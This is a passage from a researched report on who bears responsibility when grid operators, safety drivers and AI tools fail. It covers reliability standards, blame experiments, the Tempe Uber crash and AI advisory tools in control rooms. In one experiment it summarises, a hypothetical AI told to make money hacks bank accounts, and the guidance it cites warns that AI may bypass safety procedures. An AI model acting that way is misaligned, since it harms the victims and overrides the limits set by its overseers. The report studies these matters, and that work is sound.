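These texts do not apply everywhere at once. AESO's *Transmission Operations*, the Alberta version of the standard, takes effect only on 1 January 2028.

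### Certification, training and penalties

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) requires companies to staff their control desks with NERC-certified operators. As proof, companies keep the operators' certificate numbers with expiry dates, and work schedules showing who was on shift. A company that leaves an uncertified person in charge of a desk breaks the standard even if nothing goes wrong.

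A footnote to this standard comes closest to giving an individual a duty. An uncertified person may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same desk. The earlier version, NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (2011), states that this operator "has ultimate responsibility" for the tasks. The phrase had a limited purpose. In reply to stakeholders' comments on a draft, the drafting team said that no trainee should be left in control of the main grid (NERC, 2010). Out of context, the phrase could make an operator sound answerable for everything that happens at the desk. The footnote sets no penalty for the supervising operator.

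Operators earn a certificate by passing an exam and keep it by completing approved courses, according to NERC. Those who let it lapse can no longer work a control desk unsupervised. NERC's certification rules have also allowed it to discipline operators for wilful, gross or repeated breaches of the standards. An honest mistake during an emergency would not normally come close to such a breach.

Training is also the employer's job. NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2) requires each company to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability and to build a systematic training programme for its operators. The standard it replaced, which FERC addressed in *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), required companies to give every operator emergency training and verify that each one could perform the assigned tasks. Con Edison did not regularly test its operators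 in this way before 1977.

Computer staff received less attention. FERC later recalled that the Task Force had urged NERC to require training for them in recognising abnormal behaviour by automated systems. But FERC had directed NERC only to "consider" including the people who support control-room software, according to its *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014). This was a weak response, given the part such staff had played in the Ohio blackout.

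Penalties follow the same division. ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that share enforcement with NERC. According to its *CMEP Monthly Update Letter May 2026* (2026), the current enforcement manual covers the compliance of a "registered entity", meaning an organisation, and the sanctions for confirmed violations. The settlements after the 2011 blackout were also all with organisations. The employer decides whether an operator who ignores a standard loses pay or a job.

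### Maintenance in Wyoming

In November 2025 about 250,000 customers in parts of Wyoming, South Dakota and Montana lost power, and a coal-fired generating unit shut down. *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power* (Bleizeffer, 2026) cites a report indicating that inadequate communication during maintenance projects was to blame. In July 2026 Wyoming authorities called on Rocky Mountain Power, one of several companies affected, to explain its part in the failure.

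North America already had a mandatory rule, R8, which requires companies to warn each other about operations that could cause an emergency. Nobody necessarily broke it, because the duty depends on a company recognising that its work could cause an emergency. People doing routine maintenance may see no such danger, just as E.ON's staff saw none in switching off the line over the Ems.

Readers can also infer very little about personal fault from the phrase "inadequate communication." It could mean that a planner failed to share a schedule weeks earlier, or that two operators misunderstood each other on the telephone that day. An operator who received the schedule and didn't read it is more at fault than one who never received it and so could not have checked it.

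Tool failures also continue. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter July 2026* (2026) announced two NERC notices on lessons from recent events. One concerned a switch to a backup in the system that collects grid measurements and sends commands, and the other concerned a loss of telecommunications that NERC attributed to poor oversight of a contractor. The letter also reported that the North American grid as a whole had remained reliable in 2025. Isolated failures are therefore weak evidence against the rules, particularly as nobody can count the blackouts that working alarm monitors have prevented. They do show that a company with a formal duty can still leave its operators without information.

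### Records and reputation in Britain

A 2026 dispute in Britain, where NERC's standards do not apply, involved the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's grid. The dispute concerned whether people in a control room feel free to act and to keep honest records, something that is hard to write into any standard.

NESO kept the country supplied during a heatwave from 22 to 26 June, but on the evening of 23 June the frequency was below 49.8 hertz, the bottom of NESO's normal range, for long periods, though it remained within the legal limits. In July Claire Coutinho, a Conservative member of parliament, said that whistleblowers had raised concerns about grid security, record keeping and possible interference by NESO's Corporate Affairs staff in operational decisions.

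The law firm Eversheds Sutherland interviewed 36 witnesses and published its review on 19 October. According to EconoTimes' *Britain’s Grid Inquiry Finds No Evidence Staff Were Told to Hide Records* (2026), the firm found no evidence that anyone had told staff to delete, alter or suppress records, or that Corporate Affairs had directly interfered with control room decisions. This is substantial evidence against the most serious allegation.

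The review leaves open whether there was informal pressure. An operator who knows that managers dislike bad publicity may delay declaring an emergency, or describe it mildly in the log, without being told to. Some witnesses told the reviewers that senior leaders did not clearly understand control room work or the strain on the people doing it. The reviewers recommended changes to how staff raise concerns and how NESO responds, and NESO accepted the recommendations.

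Ofgem, the energy regulator, is separately investigating whether workplace culture or worry about NESO's reputation affected decisions and procedures. It is also examining whether the grid stayed secure, which the law firm was not asked to judge. NESO's own review team must send Ofgem its final report by 11 December 2026, and Ofgem aims to publish its conclusions on security by the end of January 2027. Until then it would be unfair to judge whether the control room followed its procedures.

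Operators, like regulators, need honest records. The telephone recordings from 1977 damaged the New York operator's case in some ways, but they also showed that he had been misled about a tie line. In North America, reliability coordinators have to keep operator logs and voice recordings for only 90 days to show compliance with IRO-018, unless an investigation requires them for longer. If an inquiry is slow and nobody orders the records kept in time, evidence in an operator's favour could be lost.

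### Whether the rules let careless people off

These rules are arguably too soft on individuals, some of whom may take less care if only their employer is penalised. A company that fails to act breaks R1 whether its operator never received a warning or read it and did nothing. FERC and NERC fined no individuals over the missed step in Arizona, and NERC did not penalise the operators it called "complicit" in Ohio.

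But individuals could not carry out most of these duties. An operator cannot buy an alarm monitor, set up a data link to the neighbouring company or organise a simulator exercise. Personal fines would also do little to prevent slips of attention. The Arizona technician already had a strong reason to be careful, because the technician's own safety was at stake.

Fines could also make operators more hesitant. An operator who might be fined personally for cutting off customers unnecessarily has a reason to call a manager first. The threat of a fine also gives operators a reason not to report their mistakes, but rules such as R9 work only if people report failures promptly.

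The objection is stronger for an operator who knowingly ignores a danger or repeatedly fails at the job. Employers can retrain, move or dismiss such people, and the threat of a penalty against the company gives them a reason to do so. But employers are not neutral. E.ON blamed human error within days of the German blackout, while Con Edison had a legal interest in defending its operator. An outside body's decision about the operator's certificate is likely to be fairer, if such decisions are limited to serious or repeated misconduct.

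Under the current rules, operators can lose their certificates for gross misconduct, but TOP-001-6 does not protect operators whose employers punish them for a justified decision to shed load. The 2006 report suggested putting this protection in a NERC standard if it was meant to cover every operator. A short requirement in such a standard, binding the company as the other requirements do, would do more to get load shed in time than fining an operator who hesitated.

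## How people and courts blame the human overseer

North America's reliability standards place almost every duty on companies, but they do not control whom newspapers, jurors or prosecutors blame. After the 2011 blackout, headlines blamed one worker in Arizona, while regulators penalised companies. After a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the woman supervising the car but not the company that had developed its driving system. The idea of a moral crumple zone is one explanation for such outcomes, and several experiments provide evidence about it.

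### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb blame and so protect the technology. By her definition, this happens when others misattribute responsibility to someone "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system".

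She based the idea on two accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room staff had to infer the amount of water from a tank that stayed full. They concluded that there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a headline, although the accident had begun with clogged filters and the plant's managers had ignored earlier trouble with them.

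In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected. A pilot raised the nose and the plane stalled. When the plane's angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. It started again whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, though Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor. For decades, American aviation rules had made the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft. Elish argues that automation took over much of the control while responsibility stayed with the pilot.

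Elish's definition combines a descriptive claim, that people blame the nearest person and overlook designers, managers and the machine, with a moral claim, that they are wrong to do so because that person had too little control. Evidence that people assign blame this way does not show that they are wrong, since an overseer who attracts a lot of blame may deserve it. Elish accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse and that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable. She objects that "human error" usually refers to the people at the controls and not to those who designed the system.

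She also limits the descriptive claim to public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not legal liability. It does not apply to every accident. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses, and plaintiffs and the press blamed the manufacturer or its software instead of the technicians. By the time the public heard about the overdoses, months of inquiry had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish expects crumple zones to form mostly in the immediate aftermath of a well-publicised accident, which is when the Arizona grid company pointed to its technician.

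### When a person and a machine share the driving

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues asked Americans to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one who drove and a second who monitored the first and could override them. Each driver could be a human or a machine. In some crashes, only the second driver made a mistake, by overriding the first and swerving into the pedestrian. In others, both made mistakes, because the first stayed on course towards the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene. Participants rated each driver's blame from 0 to 100, and in the first three studies they also rated how much each had caused the death.

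When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame. The mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating in the first study and 58 in the second, and whether the driver was human made no reliable difference. A person who drove correctly until a machine intervened wrongly did not take the blame for the machine's mistake.

When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

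| Study | Participants | Material | Extra points for being human | Extra points for having the last chance to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short descriptions | 16.9 | –1.8 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short descriptions | 17.5 | –6.8 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | A choice between killing one person and killing five | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | Mock news articles | 10.7 | –0.1 |
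| 5 | 2,000 people, nationally representative | Mock news articles | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The fourth column supports Elish's descriptive claim that the human protects the technology. Awad and colleagues attribute the gap to a drop in the machine's rating when it shares control with a person. A machine that drove while another machine monitored it scored 68, but one that behaved the same way with a human monitor scored 57.

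The last column fits less well with the idea that people blame whoever was closest to the accident. If they did, the driver with the last chance to prevent it should have received more blame, but there was no consistent effect of that kind. The size of the gap is also in doubt. The same mock articles produced a difference of 10.7 points among online workers but only 2.6 in the national sample, which is too small to explain much about how the public treats overseers. In every story with two mistakes, the human had made one of them, so the results show leniency towards machines more than unfairness to blameless people.

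### Newer experiments and contrary results

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 do not show a general tendency to blame the human more than the AI. The results depend largely on what the researchers compare.

The best support for Elish comes from comparing people who work with an AI to people who work with another human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) described two-member bank lending teams that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, without making clear which member had caused it. Across four studies with 1,801 participants, people rated the human 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI, even when they imagined themselves as the human. This seems to be because they saw the AI as having less autonomy than a human teammate. The experiments did not test supervisors,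 whose formal duty to catch errors might make the effect larger.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants blamed the AI more than its user when the AI clearly made the harmful choice. When a user told an AI to make money and it hacked bank accounts, participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user got 87 and the AI 47. Participants seem to have put more blame on whoever decided to do harm, even though the AI carried out the hacking in both versions.

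Another of their experiments is closer to oversight. The user left the AI unsupervised, and its developer had skipped the security tests that could have revealed the danger. Participants blamed this user significantly less than the user in the earlier version, which mentioned neither the developer nor the lack of supervision. Adding a negligent developer thus reduced the blame on the user, even though the user had now failed to supervise the AI. If real audiences react similarly, an overseer will look worst in early reports, before anyone has investigated the developer or employer.

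Other results from 2025 are mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite Mei and colleagues, who found that people blamed automated driving systems more than humans, and Brailsford and colleagues, who found that people held AI more responsible in everyday collaboration. Qiao and colleagues found roughly equal blame for humans and AI in healthcare.

An AI system cannot be a defendant in court, but most experiments on blame leave out this constraint. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents, such as a loss of data, among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. About 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI a share. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which jurors had blamed the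 AI, depending on how the researchers calculated the shift, some of its share went to the user or the victim. Dividing the AI's share in proportion to the other shares would already have sent some to the user, but the result still shows that jurors do not simply pass the AI's fault to the company.

The rules on damages determine how much this matters. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and jurors assign 60 percent of the fault to the company and 40 percent to a user with no money. If each pays only their own share, the victim recovers $60,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full $100,000 from the company. Nguyen and colleagues suggest applying that rule to those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. It would protect the victim when the user can't pay. It would not help if jurors shifted the AI's share of the fault to the victim, because the victim's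 own share is still subtracted from the damages.

Overseers judge themselves differently from how others judge them. In the last round of the drone experiment in *Don't blame me*, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their responsibility. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another. Participants with a choice may therefore have accepted some responsibility for a crash that none of their options could have prevented. An employer could exploit this by giving overseers a few options that don't work.

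### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was supervising a Volvo test car in Tempe, Arizona, as its only safety driver. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own automated driving system. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, when the car hit and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

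| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for one second | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
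| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took the wheel | Began to steer |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had serious weaknesses. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not detect that Herzberg was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and the system did not alert the safety driver when the delay began. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, that braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

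The evidence about Vasquez was also serious. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Streaming service records showed that her account was playing a television show throughout the trip. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and she had taken its three-week training course.

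Uber had made such behaviour easier. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each test car, then it gave both jobs to one person. It had no dedicated safety manager. It filmed its safety drivers but seldom looked at the recordings. It knew of the problem, because it had caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

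The NTSB said the probable cause was that Vasquez failed to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

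### What Vasquez could have done and what the law decided

Vasquez had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for the whole 5.6 seconds, and the brakes and steering worked. Uber expected safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so a careful driver might have waited to see whether the car would slow down. By a rough calculation, Vasquez could have watched for about three seconds and still stopped in time. At 44 mph, the car covered about 65 feet a second and, by the police estimate of its braking, needed about 70 feet to stop. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have covered another 97 feet first, for a total of about 170 feet, or 2.6 seconds of travel at that speed. With a slow reaction of 2.5 seconds, she could have watched for about two seconds.

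She therefore had the information, means and authority to act, and just enough time, unlike the Spanish operators in the last 38 seconds before their grid collapsed. Of Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, she lacked self-control. The New York operator also lacked it in 1977, but unlike her, he had not chosen a distraction.

By March 2019 a county prosecutor had found that Uber was not criminally liable, as Awad and colleagues noted. The safety board adopted its findings about the company eight months later. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). The offence could become a misdemeanour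 if she completed probation.

The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that a crash was inevitable once Uber put her in the car alone. The defence also disputed what she had been looking at, saying that she was reading Uber's messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the television show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. But Vasquez had told the safety board that her own phone was in her purse, the work phone was on the passenger seat and she was using the car's tablet. The tablet's records showed no such use. If she was reading work messages, Uber would deserve more of the blame, but she would still have been looking away from the road for five seconds.

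The evidence supports a finding of personal fault, so Tempe is a poor example of the strong form of Elish's moral claim. A weaker form holds, because several failures contributed to Herzberg's death and prosecutors brought a case over only one of them. The decision not to charge Uber does not show that the company was blameless, since a badly run safety programme is not necessarily a crime. Uber did face consequences outside the criminal courts, as Arizona's governor had its testing suspended and the company closed its Tempe operation two months after the crash. Vasquez lost her job in that closure.

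After the 1977 blackout, by contrast, Con Edison paid damages and its operator did not. But that was a civil case, and the plaintiff had good reason to sue the party with money. A prosecutor does not have that reason to pursue the company, and a video of a distracted driver is much easier to present to a jury than evidence of years of poor management.

### Individual blame and just culture

Neglect like Vasquez's makes the case for individual blame persuasive. She was watching television on duty, not overwhelmed by alarms or misled by a display. If an overseer can do that without being held accountable, the job is hardly oversight, and the people it is supposed to protect have little reason to trust it.

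Just culture, an approach to safety that developed largely in aviation, holds that organisations should not punish people for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but should not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. By this standard, the Arizona technician who lost his place in a switching order made an honest mistake, whereas someone who streams a show while supervising a car commits a deliberate violation. E.ON's operators in 2006 are harder to classify, because they knowingly skipped a required calculation but believed that experience made it unnecessary.

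Vasquez is a little harder to judge because the safety board called her long distraction a typical effect of complacency. She had made 73 autonomous trips around the same route, which gave her plenty of reason to relax. Complacency explains why her attention might drift, but it does much less to excuse starting a television show, if that is what she was watching.

Deterrence is a weaker argument for punishment than it looks, even for deliberate violations. Uber could already fire drivers for using a phone at the wheel, and it fired nine of the 18 it caught. The threat probably did little because the company rarely checked. A prosecution that ends more than five years after a crash may make other safety drivers more careful, but the real-time driver monitoring that Uber introduced after the crash would probably do more.

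Victims and their families also deserve to hear from someone who can explain what happened and accept responsibility, which software cannot do. But that person need not be the one closest to the accident. Vasquez could answer for looking away, but only Uber's managers could answer for leaving her alone in the car or switching off the emergency brakes.

Some inquiries separate learning from blame, partly because people who fear punishment may keep quiet. The NTSB does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The separation is imperfect, because the NTSB's finding of "probable cause" sounds much like a verdict. Newsday described Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the "main cause" when it reported her sentence.

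Uber encouraged safety drivers to report their own violations and their colleagues', though drivers who admitted using their phones could lose their jobs. No colleague reported Vasquez, and after Uber removed the second person from the car, nobody else was there to see what she was doing.

Safety drivers also knew about a hazard that no prosecution would have revealed in time. Vasquez and others told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The software was not designed to account for such pedestrians until Uber changed it after the crash. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the time of the actual impact and avoided the collision.

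## AI in grid control rooms and what its overseers can see and do

AI in grid control rooms mostly forecasts or advises, while human operators act. Their position is closer to that of the Con Edison operator in 1977, who had a dispatcher telling him what to do by telephone, than to that of the safety driver in Tempe, who had to take over from a system that drove by itself. At least one grid company, however, lets an AI tool act without an operator's approval.

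### Forecasts, advice and automatic action

ERCOT manages the grid that serves about 90 percent of Texas's load. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two current uses of machine learning. One tool forecasts how much charge batteries will hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw, and the other detects unusual prices in the electricity market. Neither tool operates grid equipment. A wrong forecast can still do harm, as a wrong assumption about the next day's generation did in southern California in 2011, but operators have some time to notice the error.

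Advisory tools propose an action. Some suggest different ways of connecting the lines at a substation, which can move power away from an overloaded line at almost no cost. Britain's NESO found such tools partly developed and in use at 13 grid companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, but considered the technology at an early stage.

Language models are the newest source of advice for grid operators. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025) presents eGridGPT, an assistant from an American national laboratory that combines language models with grid simulations. Its intended uses include automating studies of 1,000 scenarios in 30 minutes and interpreting 1,000 alarms an hour. Such help could have been useful in 2011, when alarms and calls took the western reliability coordinator's study operator away from his studies. But an assistant that condenses alarms can leave one out,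 and the operator would then have no more reason to suspect a problem than FirstEnergy's operators had when their alarms stopped.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reviews research on language-model assistants for grid control rooms. In a common design, the language model passes calculations to conventional grid software, because following a fluent recommendation may still break a voltage limit or overload a line. GAIA, one of the systems in the review, also assesses safety but leaves every final decision to human dispatchers.

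Swissgrid, the Swiss grid company, has automated the routine decision of which control energy to activate. Control energy is power the company calls on at short notice to correct an imbalance between generation and demand. Swissgrid's Optimizer predicts the imbalance, selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically. It began as an advisory tool that operators hardly used, partly because it took too much time, according to Swissgrid (2026). Operators also asked why a machine should suddenly be better at something they had done for decades. The company brought in interns to help use the tool in the control centre, then introduced a fully automatic version between January and May 2025. Operators now regularly check the results.

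Operators were reluctant to use the advice, and the system that followed no longer needed their agreement. That may have been sensible, since buying control energy is frequent and repetitive, and Swissgrid thought operators often lacked the time to analyse all the data. But operators now mainly review what the tool has done instead of deciding beforehand. Swissgrid's article does not explain how an operator would catch a bad activation in time or stop it, although it would be surprising if there were no way to do so.

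### GridOptions, from forecast to switching plan

GridOptions, an advisory tool at the Dutch grid company TenneT, is unusually well documented. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a grid company's control room, though one of them helped develop it.

GridOptions deals with the kind of switching that E.ON's operators got wrong in 2006, when they joined two busbars. A breaker called a coupler joins the busbars in a substation. Opening it splits the substation in two and changes the paths that power can take. The first version of GridOptions covered nine substations on part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid and allowed at most three open couplers. If each substation had one coupler and ten ways of dividing its lines between the two halves, there would be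 1 + 90 + 3,600 + 84,000 = 87,691 possible layouts. Checking each layout for every hour of a day would take more than two million calculations, not including tests for the loss of a line.

The tool starts from TenneT's model of the grid and its forecasts of generation and demand for the next day. According to Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, it then works in four steps:

1. It makes a fast, approximate calculation of the flows for every permitted layout at every time step, both with all equipment in service and after each single failure.
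2. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits, and favours those that remain usable for much of the day.
3. It links layouts into plans for the whole day and gives each plan a cost. Two of the five objectives concern the loading of the lines, and the other three concern how complicated the plan is and how much switching it needs.
4. It selects 20 to 30 plans that differ from one another and recalculates them with the full simulator that TenneT uses in normal operations.

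The weights in the third step strongly affect which plan ranks highest. If all the weight is on avoiding switching, the highest-ranked plan is to leave the grid alone, even if its lines are more heavily loaded. No set of weights is correct for every day, so the tool tries many sets at random and keeps the best plans for each set.

The operator sees a table with one block for each plan. For every time step, the table shows the highest line loading with and without a failure, as well as the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loadings above warning thresholds. The default plan keeps all the couplers closed, which operators prefer when it is feasible. In one example, the default plan left lines overloaded for several hours if another element failed, while an alternative removed the overloads at all but one time step. The operator can also open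 detailed results for each possible failure and a drawing of the switches to change at each substation.

The operator chooses the plan, possibly for reasons the program had no data on, and is responsible for carrying it out. Relatively simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. Voltage is not one of the five objectives, though it could be added. After the Iberian blackout, an operator would also want to know how a plan affects voltage.

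The first version of the tool relied on exhaustive calculation and search, so the term "AI" fits it only loosely. Its developers mention machine learning only as a way to make later versions faster. Using calculation and search makes the tool easier to oversee, because anyone with the grid model can recalculate a plan's effect.

TenneT also limited the tool's first deployment to testing a fixed shortlist of layouts against each day's forecast. A full search took too long, and a new set of unfamiliar plans each day could have overwhelmed operators, who need to understand a plan thoroughly before they use it. The developers expected to update the list about once a month, after going through the new plans with the operators. The shortlist may not include the best plan for an unusual day, but operators know the plans on it.

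### Operators and AI advice under test

The best evidence on how operators use GridOptions comes from a small study by Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. The tool's eight users, all senior operators, took part one at a time in TenneT's control room. Each worked through 11 short tasks with known correct actions, and three later used the tool more freely.

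| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Success in the tasks | 90 | 8 |
| Trust in AI tools | 69.2 | 8 |
| Ease of use | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0 | 3 |

Four operators completed every task without help, two asked a question near the end, two needed help more often, and none failed. These results indicate that operators can find their way around the tool, but they provide little evidence about whether it improves their decisions. The workload score is especially weak evidence because it comes from three people who were not in an emergency, and the researchers had picked two of them for doing so well in the tasks.

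The study also included no case in which the tool gave poor advice. Its developers argue that offering several plans, with evidence for and against each, makes operators less likely to trust the tool too much or too little. That is plausible, but testing it would require some bad plans. Operators in the study sometimes skipped the substation drawings because they already knew which switches to change. This saves time when the shortlist is familiar, but an operator who keeps the habit after an update could miss a change.

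The study was part of AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for electricity, rail and air traffic control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, describes 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios for future tests, including simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. It includes no results from operators.

In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) listened to TenneT's operators think aloud in two sessions and then designed a more interactive version of GridOptions. The existing tool only passes information to the operator. In the new design, an operator who had just lost a line could name a region and ask for a plan within five minutes, though even that would have been too long for E.ON's last switching decision in 2006. Nobody has yet tested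 the design on operators.

An older American experiment, described in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), did record what happened when an expert disagreed with the software. Working in a replica control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, he solved seven simulated grid problems, each with and without ACAT, an early neural-network tool that recommended ways to prevent overloads and voltage problems. Because he was the only participant, the results can suggest further research but cannot support general conclusions.

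The operator was slower with ACAT's advice in four of the seven scenarios, by 19 to 96 percent. The differences were not statistically significant, and in one of the other three scenarios he already remembered the answer. ACAT identified places on the grid by number, but operators know substations by name, so he had to translate before he could act. In most scenarios he trusted the written procedures more than the tool.

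ACAT also recommended load shedding too often. He was right to refuse, and he solved every problem without it. But when a tool recommends a last resort for ordinary problems, operators learn to ignore the tool, and they may do so even when load shedding is needed.

In the scenario where he took almost twice as long with the tool, it helped him solve the problem with much smaller changes to the grid. In another scenario, he made a mistake that had little to do with the quality of the tool's advice. He found a solution in the study software that cleared every violation, but he left out one switching step on the simulated live grid because he was confident he did not need it, and some violations remained.

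### Automation bias and lost skills

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. People may follow wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. FirstEnergy's silent alarms led to the second kind of error, but experiments on AI advice often measure only whether people follow wrong advice.

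In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation that contradicted it, and could then change their answer. Members of the American public followed wrong advice in 9 percent of trials, and West Point cadets did so in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias about 7 percent of the time in work on medical tissue samples. Time pressure did not make it more frequent. It may have made the errors worse, but there were too few cases to be sure. The time pressure came from a countdown, which differs from a heavy caseload and even more from a failing grid.

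Experts may do better than these figures suggest when they are doing their usual work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 sets of results. Most of the studies that found automation bias used online workers with little stake in the answer or tested experts outside their usual work. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent among experts doing realistic tasks.

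This is moderately good news for control rooms, where operators know the work and care about the result. But a short experiment can't reproduce the effect of working for years with a tool that has nearly always been right. Operators also make the opposite mistake of dismissing good advice, as FirstEnergy's did with AEP's correct warnings. Training that only teaches suspicion of AI would make that mistake more common. Operators need to practise with a mixture of good and bad advice, and with a tool that gives no warning when it should.

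Loss of manual skill is harder to assess, because people have warned about it more than they have measured it. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, warned in 2024 that less human oversight can leave people with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven decisions affect the grid. Swissgrid's Optimizer shows how this could happen. Its current operators chose control energy by hand for years and know what a sensible choice looks like. Someone who joins in 2030 may only ever check the tool's results. If the Optimizer then fails on a difficult day, that person will have to choose control energy by hand for the first time, under pressure. Regular shifts without the tool would reduce the risk, though some choices on those days would be more expensive.

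### What official guidance asks for

In December 2025 nine government agencies from seven countries, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computer systems that run physical equipment. The agencies warn that a model of a physical process can drift, or gradually stop matching the process, and that AI may bypass safety procedures. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the agencies end by stressing human decision-making, failsafe mechanisms and the detection of abnormal behaviour.

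Of these, the failsafe is probably the most dependable, because it doesn't need anyone to notice a problem. The first is usually called "human in the loop", a phrase that covers both a GridOptions user with an evening to compare plans and someone with ten seconds to approve a recommendation they can't check. The phrase means little until the grid company says what that person can see, how long they have and what happens if they do nothing.

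In 2025, ERCOT listed the absence of safety guardrails and poor adaptation to physical principles among the weaknesses of language models, and saw the models as supporting tools under expert supervision. Models have improved a good deal since then, but a switching plan still needs to be checked against the physics of the grid. Operators may also find a model's advice harder to question as it becomes right more often.

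### Supervising an AI agent compared with supervising a grid

An AI agent uses a model to choose and carry out a series of actions, such as running software or changing records. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes a cautious design for grid engineers. When an engineer asks what would happen if a certain line failed, the agent drafts a plan. It runs the calculations only after the engineer approves the plan, and it asks for approval again before a new round of work. Waiting for approval suits a study because the delay doesn't interrupt any customer's power. Overseeing an agent that acts on live systems differs from a grid operator's job in several ways.

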